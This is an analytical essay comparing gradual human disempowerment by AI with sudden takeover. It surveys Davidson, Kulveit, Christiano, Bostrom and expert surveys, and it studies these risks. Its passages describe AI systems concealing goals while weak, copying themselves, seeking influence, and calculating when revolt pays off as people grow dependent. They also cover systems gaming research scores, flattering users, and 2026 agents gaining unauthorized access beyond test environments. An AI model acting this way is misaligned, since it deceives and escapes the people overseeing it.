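In the discussion of the original paper, one of its defenders reduced this disagreement to a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, on condition that its people stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender expected Team A to win, but with its people no longer in power.

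A critic replied that B's AI could seek power by the same methods and still let B's people decide how to use what it gained. Keeping people alive would cost little, since the critic estimates that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output today. B would therefore have an almost even chance of winning.

If alignment is still unsolved, B has to spend time on it. In the critic's example, B could start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. B spends an extra month on alignment, and this work succeeds half the time. B stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a 1/3 chance. Its chance of winning with people in charge is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, compared with 1/2 if alignment were already solved.

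That is a heavy loss, but B suffers it only once. The critic expects the losses from safety to be mostly one-time, whereas the defender expects them to recur. Suppose the teams start with equal resources and otherwise grow at the same rate. If B gives up 10% of its resources once, its share of the total stays at 47%. If it instead falls behind A by 2% every year, its share drops to 27% after fifty years and 12% after a hundred.

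Davidson could fairly call the recurring case a misalignment problem, because the systems that win aren't the ones that do what people want. But people could know how to build aligned AI and still be unable to use it without falling behind competitors. Further research would help only if it made trustworthy systems nearly as competitive as the others.

### Would partial alignment last?

Davidson thinks gradual loss of control is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but not badly enough to seek power. He doubts this would last, because people would have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If these systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. Systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work while pretending to help would pose the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

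He allows for a third possibility, in which the systems care only about getting a good score for their research, without helping much or hiding anything. People would probably notice the poor results. Their attempts to fix the problem might produce properly aligned AI or, by accident, AI that seeks power on a global scale. But he concedes that the systems might continue to care only about their scores.

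Some people who expect alignment to improve gradually think a system could pass every test but have faults that appear only over many years. Companies might also build AI that is excellent at profitable work but mediocre at studying slow social problems. Others reply that gradual progress can be fast and might take months rather than decades.

Partial alignment can last even when AI researchers do honest and useful work, as long as new abilities keep bringing new flaws. Suppose an AI system has 100 flaws and helps to build its successor, which helps to build the next. If each generation has a fifth fewer flaws than the one before, 11 remain after ten generations. If each has a fifth more, there are 619. These are the two outcomes Davidson expects. But if each generation removes a fifth of the flaws it inherits and adds 10 new ones, because it is more capable and does harder work, the number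 settles at 50. Davidson raises a similar possibility, that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex.

### Twenty developers and a public that prefers flattery

Davidson also wrote the best case he could against his own view. In his first version, AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. About twenty companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds of others adapt and sell it. The only competitive systems divert more than 99% of the value they produce towards their own aims, and owners accept this because they would fall behind their rivals without them.

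People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that an AI's aims are as good as their own, and others claim not to care what happens in twenty years. Duvenaud described a similar change in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said people might come to think it irresponsible to support ordinary humans when the same resources could run perhaps millions of morally superior virtual beings. In Davidson's story, most customers choose AI that plays down the losses, and developers do less research into those losses. A minority still wants the truth, but others take its warnings as attacks on their status. The minority also dislikes the AI business and starts fewer companies, so its share of wealth shrinks.

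Leaders fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them and none expects to die. They also can't verify each other's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it would keep an agreement. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass on what it learned.

Davidson found the story coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Such changes often happen as an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. Someone replied in the comments that most old people lose their influence long before they die, as they leave work and lose touch, and that AI might cause nearly everyone to lose influence in this way.

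His second version assumes that alignment is solved. Companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI, because customers reward whatever pleases them in the short term. A company that won't admit its AI flatters people may give the same AI to its own executives. Governments choose AI that justifies what they are already doing, so when a catastrophe approaches, nobody in power gets a warning. Some people may still find honest AI, but if they control less than 1% of the world's wealth, the majority can outvote them and waste the rest.

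Davidson found this version "more convincing than I'd expected", though he still doesn't think it's a large risk. AI has to be truthful about anything its users can check, and that honesty might carry over to things they can't check. Employees would also have good reasons to want honest models for themselves.

A historical example from the comments supports his view less than it first seems to. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he attacked its privileges, because few writers on its own side were as witty. With AI, someone on a small budget could produce equally entertaining arguments for keeping people in charge, and readers might prefer those. But AI would also have given the court flattering writing as witty as Voltaire's, and the court might then have stopped reading him.

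### Aligned with whom?

A flattering AI adviser does what its developer intends and tells users what they like to hear. Whether it counts as aligned depends on the definition, and Kulveit thinks much of the dispute also depends on how "aligned" is defined. In his reply to Davidson, he took it to mean roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AI that is aligned in this sense, but not if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that he would worry much less even with AI that met only the weaker standard.

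Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they were aligned with the state, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed, leaving no human with real power. If they were aligned with the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice they were losing power and change the systems' goals, and why AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

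Suppose a tax authority's AI applies the law as written and refuses improper orders from ministers. Voters would want that, because it prevents corruption. But it would also refuse a minister who tried to regain control by an irregular route. The system would exist to collect revenue, and protecting people would be left to others. Davidson's questions are still good ones, because parliament could change the law and the system would then have to follow the new one. Kulveit's case is strongest where the legal route has also become too slow or complicated for people to use.

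In a similar discussion about companies under the original paper, the critic expected shareholders and directors to ask AI advisers whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and to vote against it if so. The critic argued that if a few companies escaped their owners' control anyway, courts and the rest of society could contain them, and people would lose only part of the world's resources.

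A co-author replied that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions as much as they direct them. He imagined an AI adviser that truthfully tells a user that people are losing control and that the government needs massive reform. The adviser then says it can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. He doubted that any developer was seriously trying to align AI with individual users. Chatbots usually follow their developer's rules as well as the user's requests. But a large shareholder can vote against a bad proposal without illegal advice, so the critic's argument is stronger for powerful people than for everyone else.

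### A representative for everyone

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving everyone a loyal personal AI, as capable as the law allows, would help only "at the margin". He imagines that individuals start with 60% of influence, corporations with 20% and states with 20%. If individuals get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and can pay for better ones.

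Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human, so the plaintiff can sometimes outwit them. If both sides relied on AI instead, Kulveit would expect the plaintiff's cheap model to lose to an expensive one with no limit on its thinking time. Companies would also gain more from AI than citizens would. At present, companies have to work through many separate people, who lose information and struggle to coordinate. AI systems working for one company could share everything, whereas those working for millions of citizens would have different and often conflicting aims.

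Nobody knows how much an advantage in intelligence helps in such negotiations. Kulveit's research group tried to find out by having AI systems bargain with each other, but cut back almost all of the work because it lacked funding. If a moderately capable representative can recognise and refuse a bad deal, a stronger opponent may gain little.

He concludes that individuals would also need something like a state whose purpose was to empower its citizens. One commenter proposed that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under set rules in a parliament as large as the population. That would remove the inequality among citizens, but probably only a government that still answered to its citizens would set it up.

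### A pension fund with loyal advisers

Suppose a pension fund has 100,000 members with £100,000 each. AI systems manage the money, and every member has a truthful AI adviser that is loyal to that member alone. The fund can invest in companies that keep people in charge and return 5% a year, or in companies that leave every decision to AI and return 6%.

The advisers would do much of what Davidson hopes. Few people read their pension fund's annual report, but the advisers would read all of it and explain what the managers were doing. Members could vote out the trustees, or sue if the managers broke the fund's rules. If the managers used better AI than any member could afford, the members could each pay £10 a month, which would raise £12 million a year for their own auditor. This would be fairly easy to arrange because the members all want a secure pension. Citizens of a country agree on much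 less, so Kulveit's doubts about coordination apply more to them.

The advisers help less when members vote on where to invest. Choosing the 5% companies would cost each member £1,000 a year. Suppose a world where every company kept people in charge would be worth £3,000 a year to each member, and that this benefit grows in proportion to the share of the market whose owners insist on it. This fund owns 1% of the market, so choosing the 5% companies would be worth only £30 a year to each member, and a truthful, loyal adviser would recommend the 6% companies.

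Members of every other small fund would get the same advice. They would all end up £2,000 a year worse off than if every fund had chosen restraint, even though every adviser told the truth and no AI disobeyed anyone. So people could hand over decisions they would rather keep even if no AI were misaligned.

Davidson could reply that the advisers would also be good at negotiating. An agreement would benefit its members if the funds that joined owned more than a third of the market. But each small fund would do even better by staying out, because each of its members would save £1,000 and lose only £30, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. A fund that owned 40% of the market would act without waiting for the others, because its restraint alone would be worth £1,200 to each member, more than the £1,000 they would give up. Having few decision-makers makes cooperation easier, as Davidson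 says, but it also leaves most people with no say in the decision.

The example also doesn't show everyone losing control, because the funds still own the companies and could together order them to put people back in charge. Everyone would lose control only if that order failed, perhaps because the companies' AI followed charters that nobody could amend in practice, or because no human could still run the companies. If large shareholders could give the order but small ones couldn't, power would be concentrated in the large shareholders. Here, Kulveit and colleagues are right about how people could lose control with aligned AI, but Davidson is right that they need a further argument to show that nobody could regain it.

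### Where the two sides differ

Most of the disagreement comes down to five premises.

| Premise | Davidson and other critics | Kulveit and other defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Whom AI inside an institution obeys | The people who formally control it | The institution, whose interests can differ from theirs |
| What trustworthy AI costs | Mostly a delay or expense that people bear once | A disadvantage that recurs as long as competition lasts |
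| What leaders do with truthful advice | They ask for it and protect their own power | They may not get it, may ignore it, or may accept a bad deal knowingly |
| How many people have to agree | A few dozen | Far more, with rival interests and no easy way to verify promises |
| Whether partial alignment lasts | Probably not, because AI will either improve it or sabotage the work | It may last for decades, with faults that appear slowly |

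There is already a little evidence on the third premise. Claude users were unusually likely to approve of conversations that could distort their judgment. Heads of government have more at stake than someone asking a chatbot about a relationship, and they can pay for a second opinion. But they choose their own advisers, and many have chosen people who agreed with them.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. Even very bad governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large part of their population, partly because they needed people to work. If AI took over that work, a fault in the AI systems governments relied on could do far more harm than the same fault would today. So even someone who agrees with Davidson that misalignment is the main danger has reason to care whether people remain economically necessary.

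## How does gradual loss of control compare with a sudden takeover?

Misaligned AI also causes the catastrophe that most people imagine first, a sudden takeover in which one AI system becomes far more capable than people and takes control within days or weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Of the several scenarios in the book, this is the one most readers remember, and later writers have often presented gradual loss of control as an alternative to it.

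### One system takes over

Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers build an AI system that depends on them for improvements. It then becomes better at AI research than they are, and each improvement it makes to itself speeds up the next. Once it can plan against people, it conceals its goals and prepares in secret, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to help. It acts openly only when it has a decisive strategic advantage and nobody can stop it.

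Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no interference, so an AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to seek influence and avoid shutdown. It also has a reason to behave well while it is weak, so good conduct in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first failure of a system much more capable than people.

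Power is useful for many goals, but that doesn't show that an AI system will seek it, let alone enough to disempower everyone. A teacher could do a lot for a school with a million pounds, but very few would steal the money. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists several reasons to doubt that a takeover could be so fast, including that people build AI in small steps and add controls as they go, and that physical limits would slow a system trying to improve itself. Those limits are less reassuring if a system could improve a great deal on the computers it already had.

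The table compares this scenario with gradual loss of control.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months, after rapid gains in capability | Years to decades |
| AI systems involved | One, or a few acting together | A great many, with different owners |
| Must AI seek influence? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Warning signs | Deception or resistance to shutdown in tests, unless the system hides them | Lost wages, lost skills and decisions nobody can change, often alongside excellent statistics |
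| Point of no return | When a system gains a decisive strategic advantage | Hard to locate, and perhaps clear only afterwards |
| What would help | Better alignment, secure computers, delaying dangerous capabilities | Keeping people's bargaining power and their means of correction |

Some remedies work against only one of these two risks. A reliable off switch would prevent most takeovers, but a country that could no longer run its courts without AI wouldn't dare to use it.

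### Scenarios in between

Many published scenarios share features of both gradual loss of control and sudden takeover. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves, how many systems end up in control and what those systems pursue.

A fast change can involve several AI systems. In Critch's "flash economy", a faster version of his production web, several become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid conflict. During the first year, much of humanity gets free housing and food. By the second year, people depend completely on the systems and can no longer resist them.

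A slower change can also end with one system in charge. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a world in which AI spreads through the economy without any sudden jump in ability. One system then buys more computing power than its rivals and uses it to improve itself until it can defeat them all.

| Scenario | How AI improves | Who ends up in control | What the systems pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
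| Bostrom's takeover | In a sudden jump | One system | A badly chosen goal, or one that arose by accident in training |
| Critch's flash economy | In a jump lasting months | Several systems | Production in their own industries |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Fast, without a jump | One system that pulls ahead | Either kind of goal in Bostrom's takeover |
| Critch's production web | Step by step | Many systems | Production |
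| Christiano's Part I | Step by step | Many systems | Measurable proxies |
| Christiano's Part II | Step by step | Many systems | Goals that arose by accident, for which influence is useful |

In every row of the table, AI systems with goals that people wouldn't choose end up making the most important decisions. The table therefore excludes gradual loss of control with aligned AI, although that could look much the same to someone living through it.

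The pace also varies within each row. *Tales of takeover in CCF world*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explores a forecast by Davidson in which AI improves continuously but fast, and people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human ability. Something like gradual loss of control might then happen over just a few years, leaving people much less time to notice it.

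### How dependence could end in a collapse

Part II of *What failure looks like* is the best-known account of a slow process that ends suddenly. It begins in the same world as Part I, where AI systems do useful work throughout the economy and people rely on them more each year. Christiano also worries that training could produce systems that want influence for their own purposes. Developers search through a huge number of possible systems and keep those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing what developers reward is a good way to gain it.

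Christiano didn't know how often systems would learn to seek influence. Many different goals would give a system reason to do so, while the intended goal is a single, specific one. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

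An influence-seeking AI system would be hard to remove. If developers favour systems that seem honest, it does best by seeming honest. Inspectors can catch it only if they understand something it doesn't. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, other AI systems have to do the inspecting, and those might seek influence as well.

At first, such a system would mostly make itself useful, but that could change as people come to depend on AI. Suppose continued cooperation would bring the system influence worth 10, a successful revolt 100 and a failed revolt nothing. Revolt then offers more expected influence only if its chance of success is above 10%. While people can still run the banks, power stations and police themselves, that chance might be 1%. If dependence on AI raises it to 15%, the system would turn against people, even though its goals and abilities haven't changed.

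Christiano expects control to break down when society is already in trouble, for example during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, and the disturbance puts others in conditions unlike those they were trained for, so they fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. Influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating, because people can't recover and punish them. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

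The risk depends heavily on whether failures are correlated. Suppose a country can cope with losing up to three of its ten essential services at once, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing four or more is about 0.1%. If all ten services run on the same AI model and fail together, the chance is 5%, about fifty times as high. Having many AI systems instead of one is therefore much safer only if they are different enough not to fail, or revolt, together.

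The scenario in Part II would probably reach its point of no return earlier than the one in Part I, because its AI systems only have to make sure that people can't take back control. The systems in Part I have to keep crime figures and incomes looking good, which takes skill.

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use the term "state of vulnerability" for a similar condition. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and authority to cause a loss of control, but nothing has triggered one yet. The trigger could be misaligned AI or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the economic and strategic pressure to use AI in critical work. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. But if they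 are right, even someone who worries only about sudden catastrophes has a reason to care about gradual dependence on AI.

### Does one make the other more likely?

Gradual loss of control could make a sudden takeover much easier. An AI system trying to seize a country today would have to deal with its soldiers, police officers and engineers. If machines had replaced most of them, it might only have to control the machines' software. Fewer people would know how to restore the services it disrupted, and other AI systems would be responsible for detecting the attempt.

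Gradual loss of control could also make a sudden takeover less likely. An AI system that can achieve its goals by trading, lobbying and giving advice has less reason to risk a revolt. And if many companies and governments have capable AI, each may stop the others from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, in which case humanity would lose control slowly rather than through a takeover.

A failed takeover might help people stop a slow decline, because it would have a clear date, culprit and victims. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 drew a much quicker response than the fall in hiring of young workers. Jedlička argues that forecasters who extend existing trends overlook single events that can reverse those trends. A failed takeover could well be such an event.

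However, people may not get a useful warning. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a failure they can't survive. Quick fixes could also teach AI systems to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Accidents, such as AI advisers misleading ministers or an automated weapon malfunctioning, might make people trust their institutions less just when they needed to act together.

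A government might also react in the wrong way after an AI system escapes. It could order developers to isolate their test computers, which wouldn't help people who are losing their bargaining power. It could even give AI systems more authority to monitor other AI systems, which would make the government more dependent on AI.

### Why faster progress favours the sudden case

Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities), he would expect something closer to the familiar image of one system seizing control. His scenarios need time for AI to spread through society. If AI improves too quickly for that, the same problems arise inside a single laboratory.

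Speed also makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose a project that accounts for 0.1% of world output doubles its output every month while everyone else's stays the same. After ten months it produces more than the rest of the world combined. If its output doubles only every three months, this takes two and a half years. A one-year lead would be enough in the first case, but in the second the project would still have less than 2% of world output when its rivals caught up.

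A takeover probably requires less than half of world output. Hitler gained control of Germany through politics, without owning close to half of its economy. But the calculation may exaggerate the advantage of speed, because AI could help rivals copy the leader. If everything happened ten times faster, including copying, a one-year lead would last about five weeks, long enough for the leading project to double its output only once. Faster progress therefore favours a sudden takeover only if AI speeds up research more than it speeds up the spread of new methods.

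Experts have long disagreed about how fast AI will advance. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups in the early 2010s how soon AI would greatly surpass people in most professions after matching them. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Only a minority expected a fast takeoff, but few thought AI would stay near the human level for good.

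### What experts think is likely

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 people working on AI safety and governance for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among six options: Bostrom's takeover, the two parts of Christiano's essay, war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

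The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and for other scenarios 20%, but respondents disagreed strongly. For Bostrom's takeover, a quarter of answers were at or below 5% and another quarter at or above 20%, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's takeover since their first year in the field, though perhaps only because they had come to think something else would happen first.

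These figures assume that AI causes a catastrophe, so someone who put the chance of that at 10% and gave Part I 12% would put the overall chance of Part I at 1.2%. The survey also doesn't cleanly separate sudden from gradual loss. Clarke and colleagues counted Part I only if neither Part II nor Bostrom's takeover also occurred, so a long decline that ended in a collapse would have counted as Part II. A decline with aligned AI would presumably have gone under "other". In the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader noticed that the definition of an AI catastrophe seemed to include a nuclear war that better AI could have prevented. The researchers had intended this, but admitted that respondents may not have understood it that way.

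Other estimates don't separate the two possibilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised his estimate to over 10% a year later. His argument covers fast and slow takeovers, by one system or many, but excludes loss of control without power-seeking. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without asking whether this would happen suddenly or gradually. The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

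*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. This weakly suggests that experts see dependence as a common but fairly mild problem. However, most of the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take longer than five years.

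The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives no probability for loss of control in its chapter on the subject. It says only that expert opinion "varies greatly", from people who find such scenarios implausible to people who think human extinction is possible. The chapter covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. The report discusses passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI until they can no longer oversee it, only in a footnote and in part of a chapter on personal autonomy. That chapter calls it "highly speculative" that harm to individuals could add up to a wider breakdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control more broadly, to include people passively giving up control, and names gradual disempowerment as one way this could happen.

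Researchers have also studied active loss of control much more. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. This rating is not an estimate of probability. The evidence was broadest for deception and contradictory for AI systems copying themselves without help. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and researchers could not responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities.

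### What AI agents did in 2026

The studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed covered AI systems available up to mid-2025. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the other unauthorised actions by AI agents that year provide some of the realism that the laboratory studies lacked, because the targets were real and nobody had agreed to take part. After these incidents, the February report's judgment that AI systems showed only early signs of the abilities needed to undermine control looks dated.

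It is less clear whether the agents were seeking influence. An agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task gains unauthorized access as a means to its goal, which is a small step towards seeking influence. But it may have no use for that access once the task is over. The evidence would be much stronger if agents kept hidden access afterwards, spread copies of themselves or resisted being shut down. The setting also matters, because a test that rewards agents for finding weaknesses may encourage them to attack the wrong target, while an accounting program might never do so.

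The incidents are more informative about oversight. The developers meant to keep their agents inside test environments but failed. People then found out and intervened, so control wasn't lost permanently. The attacks belong near the bottom of the scale that Stix and colleagues use, which runs from deviations that are easy to contain up to human extinction. That is reassuring about those agents, but less so about more capable ones that might hide their actions better.

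The attacks are very weak evidence about slow economic or political decline. AI agents could obey every instruction and still replace most workers, and a government could become less responsive to its voters without any break-ins. A year without incidents would be reassuring about the risk of a takeover, but it would not be evidence that people were keeping their influence.

The two dangers share one cause. An agent can do more harm if it has access to bank accounts, power grids or the computers used for AI research, and companies have commercial reasons to grant that access. According to the February report, competition may also push companies to spend less on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. A firm that tries to keep up with its rivals by giving an agent more authority may therefore add to both dangers.

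## Would such a future be bad?

Anyone who calls gradual loss of control a danger assumes that people would be worse off afterwards, and that depends on what happens to them. Clarke lists four possible end states for a world in which AI systems pursuing proxies have permanently taken much of people's influence.

| End state | What happens to people | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Slow extinction | They become far less powerful than AI systems and gradually die out, as some insect species do now | Much worse |
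| Empty comfort | AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities | Worse |
| A small share | Their values are one force among many, and they can use only 1% of the resources that humanity might have reached in space | Better |
| Good lives | They lead fairly worthwhile lives because they corrected the proxies along the way, but they still miss some of what was possible | Much better |

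Clarke takes Christiano's scenario to be the small share, but he doesn't see why that outcome would be the most likely, and he leaves the question open. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, doubted that either of the better states could last. He expected almost any easily measured goal, pursued hard enough, to destroy the very specific conditions people need to live. For example, a weather-forecasting system might do best on a frozen planet, because the weather there would be perfectly predictable. He allowed that people might have decades before this happened. His argument assumes that AI systems push their goals to the extreme, but in the good-lives state people correct them before they do.

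### Would people have what they need to live?

The argument from survival has three premises: people need land, energy and raw materials; AI-run businesses will be able to pay more for these than people can; and nobody with enough power will reserve a sufficient supply for people. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on, because serving AI systems would be more profitable.

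In 2024, Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die by 2050. This is one researcher's personal estimate, and few others have given dates.

The third premise is the most doubtful. In the discussion of Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant thought it would be very cheap to support everyone alive today, even if each person had up to eight children, though later generations would need stricter limits. If feeding everyone costs 1% of world output today, it would cost 0.01% in an economy a hundred times as large. People who owned 1% of that economy could pay for it with 1% of their income, so humanity would starve only if almost everyone with wealth were indifferent.

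That calculation uses today's prices. If competition for land and energy also made food a hundred times as expensive, feeding everyone would still take 1% of output, and the same owners would have to spend their entire income on it.

Another participant thought that rulers who could afford to keep people alive might prefer something else, such as a simulation of humanity's greatest achievements. Rulers might also force everyone to move their minds into computers to save money. A welfare system that put no limit on reproduction could end up supporting frozen embryos with AI brains legally attached. These examples are far-fetched, but they show that "keeping humanity alive" can become a proxy that might be satisfied by something cheaper than a human life.

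If the survival argument's premises hold, the result is slow extinction. The result could also be empty comfort, since Kulveit and colleagues expect virtual entertainment and mood-altering drugs to become abundant even if necessities grow scarce. The argument doesn't count against the small share or good lives, because people in those futures have what they need.

### How much would people lose if they lived well?

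In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one example. Another is a civilisation that survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

The argument from lost potential assumes that the future could be enormous, perhaps spread across many stars, and that people would have used much of it well. It also assumes that whoever takes control will use most of it for things of little value, and that nobody can reverse this. If all that is true, people lose something in all of Clarke's end states, even the good-lives state, where everyone is much better off than people are now but still has less than they could have had.

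The size of the loss depends on how value grows with resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and a 1% share would be a billion. If value is proportional to the number of stars, people with that share have lost 99% of the possible value. If every tenfold increase in stars adds the same amount of value, a billion stars are worth 9 units and 100 billion are worth 11, so they have lost only about 18%.

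Whether such a future would be bad also depends on what people would have achieved otherwise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and people had a 1% chance of reaching it and would otherwise have got nothing. The expected value was 1. If they now get a small share worth 1 for certain, they have lost 99% of their potential but no expected value. If their chance had been 50%, they would also have lost 98% of the expected value.

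Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. By that definition, the small share is a catastrophe in both cases, provided AI systems waste the rest.

Someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway can reject most of this argument, because the loss is mainly to people who never get to live. That also makes the small share harder to prevent than extinction, because leaders who don't expect to die, like those in Davidson's story, have little selfish reason to save the distant future.

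### Who would correct the mistakes?

Every society makes serious mistakes, including moral ones that most of its members don't recognise. People have corrected some of them because they could change their institutions. If they permanently lose that ability, they won't be able to correct the rest. If the British government of 1700 had handed its powers to an AI system that protected property as the law then defined it, the system would have protected slavery.

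Mistakes can also come from not looking far enough ahead. Clarke imagines a health system that tries to minimise deaths in the early months of a pandemic. It recommends a complete lockdown, which damages people's mental health and livelihoods and so later causes more deaths than it prevented. If people still controlled the system, they could lift the lockdown and give the system a better objective.

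Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual loss of control could cause kinds of harm that people can't recognise in advance. Someone discussing Davidson's notes called this "indefinite pessimism", meaning the expectation of an unspecified bad outcome. A defender answered that you can expect to lose to a chess master without knowing which moves will beat you. But a chess master is trying to win, whereas AI systems that nobody can correct may not be working against anyone. The argument is a reason to expect some mistakes to last, but not to expect them to be terrible.

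It applies most clearly to empty comfort, where people no longer understand the world well enough to see what they are missing. In the small-share state, people might still correct mistakes in the part of the world they influence. The good-lives state is almost an argument for human control, because it turns out well only after people correct the proxies. If they then lost the power to correct them further, a change in circumstances could make that state much worse.

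### Is it enough to be treated well?

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that "if we're lucky", computers might keep people as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of those affected, as they see them. Having this power is enough for domination, even if it is never used, so a dog with the run of the house is still dominated by an owner who could confine it.

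*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) sets out an argument that people should not want even a friendly superintelligent AI to exist. On this argument, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. The AI would dominate them because it could interfere in their choices and they couldn't control how it did so.

Democratic governments also interfere in people's lives, but Sparrow thinks this is compatible with freedom because citizens can demand reasons, contest decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligent AI. People would be safe from domination if the AI's design made it unable to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such a system. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake it had made about what people's interests are.

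The argument applies to empty comfort and to the small share if people keep what they have only because AI systems let them. It also applies to good lives if people can make corrections only if the AI systems allow it. It adds little to the case against extinction, which is already strong.

Sparrow has in mind an AI that could decide to harm people, but gradual loss of control may not produce any such master. A citizen whose complaint gets lost among a thousand automated offices is powerless, though perhaps nobody could interfere with her at will. If leaders serve their institutions more than they direct them, an institution could be her master. Otherwise, her problem is that she has nobody to appeal to, and the argument from mistakes fits that problem better.

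Luck objects that the domination argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good, all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of the argument's premises. Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

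He illustrates this with two futures in which people corrupted by luxury decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first, their AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops them, which leaves them less free, but this future is clearly better. Parents also dominate their children, and few people think children would be better off if parents couldn't.

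These examples show that freedom can be worth giving up for something more important. But God is good by definition, whereas people would have to judge an AI system by its behaviour. And children are controlled only until they grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. Domination is therefore best seen as a real harm that a large enough benefit might outweigh.

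### Could handing over decisions give people more control?

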